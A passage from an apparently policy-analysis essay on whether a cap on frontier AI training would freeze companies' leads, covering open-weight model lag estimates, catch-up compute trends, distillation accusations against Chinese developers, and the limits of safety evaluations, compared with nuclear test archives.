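The critics' evidence also supports both sides. If Mikhailov is right that most businesses do not use the newest models, leaders could profit from a freeze, but a company six months behind could also serve most of those businesses. Bellamy's fear would then apply mainly to customers who need the strongest model. These customers may be few, but they could still matter a great deal. PYMNTS cites data showing that the top 1 percent of businesses provide the vast majority of AI developers' revenue from companies.

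## How far the comparison with AI holds

Critics of a freeze assume that the company leading when it starts will stay ahead. Nobody has yet imposed a training limit, so the nearest evidence is how quickly trailing companies have matched the leaders' models without a limit.

### How long a lead lasts

Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of questions and tasks). For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better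 than that day's best open-weight model.

The word "clearly" is needed because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, but its true value could lie anywhere from about 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on scores alone the closed models had passed Kimi's level at least five months earlier. To account for the uncertainty, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and treated the open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and the average gap grew to six months when the open model's score had to be strictly higher.

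Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. The index also covers only models with enough public results, and the leading companies do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compares public with private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Its estimate from private benchmarks may be somewhat too high, because people who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies, whose copies may perform worse than the originals. Nobody outside the companies can measure the effect of unreleased models.

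The gap also depends on which developers are trailing. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The gap through most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months.

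AISI did not tune the open models to get the most out of them, so it may have slightly underrated them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. The larger problem is that in April 2026, just before GLM-5.2 came out, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. A four-month lag can mean a large gap in ability if the leading models jumped during those months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

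Later results support the same conclusion. In August Z.ai reported that on one test of finding known software flaws, its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten the best models Anthropic and OpenAI then sold, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on a test of building attacks from such flaws. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of several hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's figure is the better guide because Z.ai chose its own tests. The British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, though it beat GLM-5.2, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports.

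All these figures are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Under a training limit, the second question is the one that matters. If a leader scores 160 and has been gaining 2 points a month, a follower that scores 152 is four months behind. If a limit stops the leader and the follower keeps gaining 2 points a month, it catches up in four months, but if the limit also halves the follower's pace, it needs eight. If the leader also has an unreleased model that scores 166, the follower has 14 points to make up, which takes seven months at the original pace and fourteen at the slower one.

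### How fast the cost of matching a model falls

The earlier example of a cap assumed that a newcomer's methods would double or triple in efficiency each year. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed in the main stage of training to reach a given capability falls about threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell much faster, by 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025.

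The researcher divided a published index of model capability into 13 levels. For each level, the researcher listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The median fall across the levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was about 60-fold.

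The individual slopes range from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, a spread that calls for caution. The steepest belongs to a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about a week later with far less compute. The slope is that steep because Grok 3 used a great deal of compute, not because methods improved that much in a week. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, the main critic in the comments, took the spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The researcher reran the numbers without Grok 3 and another large model and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold.

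The method also misses most closed models, because their developers do not publish how much compute they used. It leaves out compute used after the main stage of training, and newer models may score well partly because their developers aimed at the benchmarks. The researcher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold. Shah agreed that threefold is too low, and his forecast for one capability level implied a fall of about 13-fold. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI estimates that the yearly fall is several-fold, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

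In the earlier example, the leader's model had used ten times as much compute as the cap allowed. A newcomer needs log 10 ÷ log *r* years to make up that difference, where *r* is the yearly improvement factor.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Where the figure comes from | Time to make up a tenfold difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of the MIRI researcher's range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, main training stage only | 2.1 years |
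| 16-fold | Median across capability levels | 10 months |
| 20-fold | The MIRI researcher's best guess | 9 months |
| 60-fold | Weighted average | 7 months |
| 200-fold | High end of the MIRI researcher's range | 5 months |

On the middle estimates, the leader's large model would stay unmatched for less than a year. The leader would not necessarily lose its place, because its own capped runs would also improve, as in the earlier example.

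The rates were also measured in a period without a cap. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* counts models that learned from the output of stronger ones, on the grounds that rivals will normally use whatever models they can get. If the leaders stopped selling their best models, catch-up would be slower. A cap could also slow the discovery of new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* concludes that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and check, which also limits how well anyone can forecast a large training run from small ones.

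### How rivals copy

A company can learn from a competitor's model in ways that a weapons laboratory cannot learn from another state's tests. The most disputed is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The company sends the competitor's model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers and reasoning.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether this can make up for a shortage of compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), put together. When DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, the results depended on the size of the copy and on the subject:

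| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics problems | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled copy | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled copy | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled copy | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A distilled model about a fifth of the original's size kept nearly all of its skill at mathematics but lost almost a third of its score on science, so mathematics results alone would greatly overstate what distillation can do. Epoch AI makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but not tenfold. It also thinks that a developer that is catching up still has to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, because models learn some kinds of reasoning by trial and error rather than imitation.

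Followers also copy methods. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies built one within months, some with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. Researchers also take knowledge to new employers. But methods and people also move from followers to leaders, and Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A follower that learned a new method on the day the leader released it would still need perhaps three months for a training run.

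An open-weight release gives a rival the whole model. The rival can train it further on its own data, and the original developer cannot take it back. Theft would do the same for a closed model. A model with 397 billion parameters, the size of one of Alibaba's, takes up about 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. Judging by the nuclear cases, a stolen weapons code is hard to use without the people who tuned it, whereas a stolen model works as soon as the thief has the computers to run it. The thief would not get the records of how the developer trained the model, which the developer needs to build the next one.

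### The accusations against Chinese developers

American companies have accused Chinese ones of distillation since early 2025, when DeepSeek's success led OpenAI to announce that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models. In a letter of 12 February 2026 to a House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI also alleged in the letter that Chinese companies had used intermediaries to get round access restrictions.

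Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not offer in China. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

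The accusations continued through the year. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet. On 8 September the National Security Agency and other American agencies issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies, and on 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

The accused companies have mostly kept quiet. When Liu (2026) reported Anthropic's accusation in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's. Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the time it went to press. But the Chinese government has replied. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a Commerce Ministry spokesperson who called the September allegations groundless, described distillation as common practice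 everywhere, including in the United States, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called the June accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Critics in the West point out that the American companies have themselves been widely accused of training on other people's work without permission.

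Neither side's account shows how much the copying helped, which is what matters for a training limit. The ministry defended distillation in general without addressing the fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, which supplied the numbers, has long supported restrictions on selling chips to China and used the episode to argue for them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how far Chinese AI relies on the practice. DeepSeek's share of the alleged exchanges was under 1 percent, so copying Claude can hardly explain its position, although it may have copied other models. The case that copying helped is stronger for MiniMax, which Epoch AI thinks may have collected around 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from Claude. About 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.

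Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is skill, since the company has worked on its line of models for longer than almost anyone in the industry. The first model in that line came out in March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT.

### Copying under a training limit

A cap on large training runs would leave most of these routes open, at least on paper.

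| Route | What the rival gets | Under a cap on large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Much of a stronger model's skill, for several times less compute | Open for as long as the leader sells the model |
| Open-weight models | A complete model | Released copies stay in use, but developers may release fewer new ones |
| Published methods | A recipe, though not the data | Old recipes remain, and new ones that need large runs appear more slowly |
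| Staff moves | Experience of what works | Open |
| Stolen weights | A complete closed model | Open, and more tempting, because the model stays valuable for longer |

Distillation can bring a follower close to the model it copies but does little to help it pass that model. While the leaders keep releasing better models, followers always have something new to copy, as MiniMax's quick switch suggests. Under a cap, the leaders would stop releasing better models, so followers would gradually learn what they could from the models on sale and then have to make their own progress.

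Followers could not copy abilities that the leading developer keeps to itself. Developers already withhold some abilities for safety reasons, as the restrictions on OpenAI's Astra showed, and a government worried enough to limit training would probably encourage them to. Some open-weight developers have also become more careful. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished its safety work, and let only selected security partners use the model in the meantime. Epoch AI was listing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by October, so the delay seems to have been short.

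The cap's effect depends on what training it covers. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that every improvement came from post-training, the further training a developer does after the main run (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026)). A cap on the main run alone would not have restricted this work. Both followers and leaders could make a lot of progress this way.

The leaders would also still have more compute. Epoch AI reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on the size of a single run would limit the leader's largest new run to the size of the follower's, but a company with ten times the compute could still try ten times as many ideas. A limit on total compute would remove this advantage but would be much harder to check.

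### Test archives and AI holdings compared

| Feature | Nuclear test archive | What a frontier developer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rival produce the data again? | Only by resuming nuclear explosions | Yes for runs under the cap, no for larger ones |
| Secrecy | The state keeps the data and the product secret | The company keeps weights and records secret but sells the product to the public |
| Ease of copying | Hard, and of limited use without the people who made it | Outputs are easy to collect, and weights are a file |
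| Part played by computing power | Helps scientists use old measurements but cannot supply missing ones | The main input, which also produces new data |
| What the holder needs | Confidence that an old weapon still works | Progress to a better model |

The two cases differ most in the last row. The American lead in test data has lasted more than thirty years but, as the country cases showed, makes little difference to keeping old warheads working. AI companies' leads have mostly lasted months, but they matter much more to the companies because they compete to have the better product.

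AI holdings also lose value faster than nuclear ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A warhead built in 1990 still deters if it works, while a frontier model would be obsolete within about a year. A training limit would narrow this difference, because an old model loses value mainly when someone trains a better one.

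Secrecy is also harder for AI companies than for nuclear states. A state can keep everything it knows about its weapons secret, because they can serve their purpose without being detonated. An AI company earns money by letting customers query its model, and competitors can use the answers as training data. Selling less access reduces that risk but also reduces revenue.

The comparison holds best for records of very large training runs, which rivals could not lawfully reproduce under a cap. A company with such records would resemble a state that had tested a kind of weapon its rivals had not.

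### Evaluations beyond their range

The parallel is also strong for safety testing. An evaluation of an AI model is reliable near the tasks its designers chose, as a calibrated weapons code is near the tests its designers used.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives a model many tasks that skilled people have timed and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and could say only that Mythos Preview's figure was at least 16 hours. In June it described its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

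In a made-up example, a set of tasks contains 100 that take people less than 16 hours and five that take about 20. A model solves nearly all the short ones and three of the five long ones, so its estimated limit is above 20 hours. If it had failed one more long task, the estimate would have been below 20. The five long tasks also can't show how the model would do on 100-hour tasks, so its true limit could be 25 hours or 250.

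Unlike a weapons laboratory, METR can make more tests, since no treaty forbids it. It needs some people to write longer tasks and others to complete them so that they can be timed. Timing 50 tasks of 100 hours once each takes 5,000 hours of skilled work, and models may improve faster than evaluators can write and time new tasks.

Records of past models give a developer limited help in judging the next one. They identify old failures to check for and show how fast an ability has been growing. They cannot rule out an ability that no earlier model had, just as tests at *x* = 4, 5 and 6 could not reveal an effect that starts at 8. AISI had tracked the hacking ability of frontier models since 2023 and still saw some of the largest jumps in April 2026.

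The size of a change to a model is also a poor guide to whether earlier evaluations still apply. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's hacking skills as "emergent" in its announcement, meaning that they appeared without Z.ai setting out to train them. Epoch AI later reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An evaluation of GLM-5.2 would have been weak evidence about the safety of GLM-5.3.

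AI developers have one great advantage over weapons designers, because they can test the new model itself before they release it and need not rely on what its predecessors did. So a company with a long safety record has a head start in knowing what to look for, but a newcomer that borrows good tests can examine its own model nearly as well. The newcomer's tests would have the same limits as everyone else's.

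### Measuring the gap under a limit

One way to tell whether a training limit had frozen, widened or closed the gap would be to measure how long followers take to match the best model that existed when the limit began, on private tests they have not trained for. At the present pace, they would take roughly four to eight months. If the best follower were still well short after two years, the limit would have frozen the gap or nearly so.

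That measurement alone could mislead, because the leader may have improved since. A second measurement is how much each company gets from a new run of the same permitted size. If the leader's score at 100 units of compute rises faster than the followers' scores, the gap is widening even while the followers catch up with the old model. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the help frontier companies get from their own models was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A widening gap at equal compute would be the clearest sign that this help had become decisive.

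Researchers could gather some of the evidence before any limit. Developers sell some abilities and withhold others, so researchers can compare how soon rivals match the two kinds. If Chinese companies match Astra's restricted hacking skills as quickly as they matched models they could buy, distillation matters less than Anthropic and OpenAI claim, and withholding models would not protect a lead. If they take twice as long, a leader could protect its lead for some time by selling less. A more direct experiment would train two copies of one base model, only one of them with a stronger model's outputs, and compare them across many subjects at the same cost.

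None of these comparisons works if companies keep their best models private. Epoch AI and AISI can test only the models that companies release or give them, and a leading company under a cap would have a strong commercial reason to reserve its best model for its own research. Regulators would need every company under the cap to report the scores of its unreleased models and the compute used for each run.
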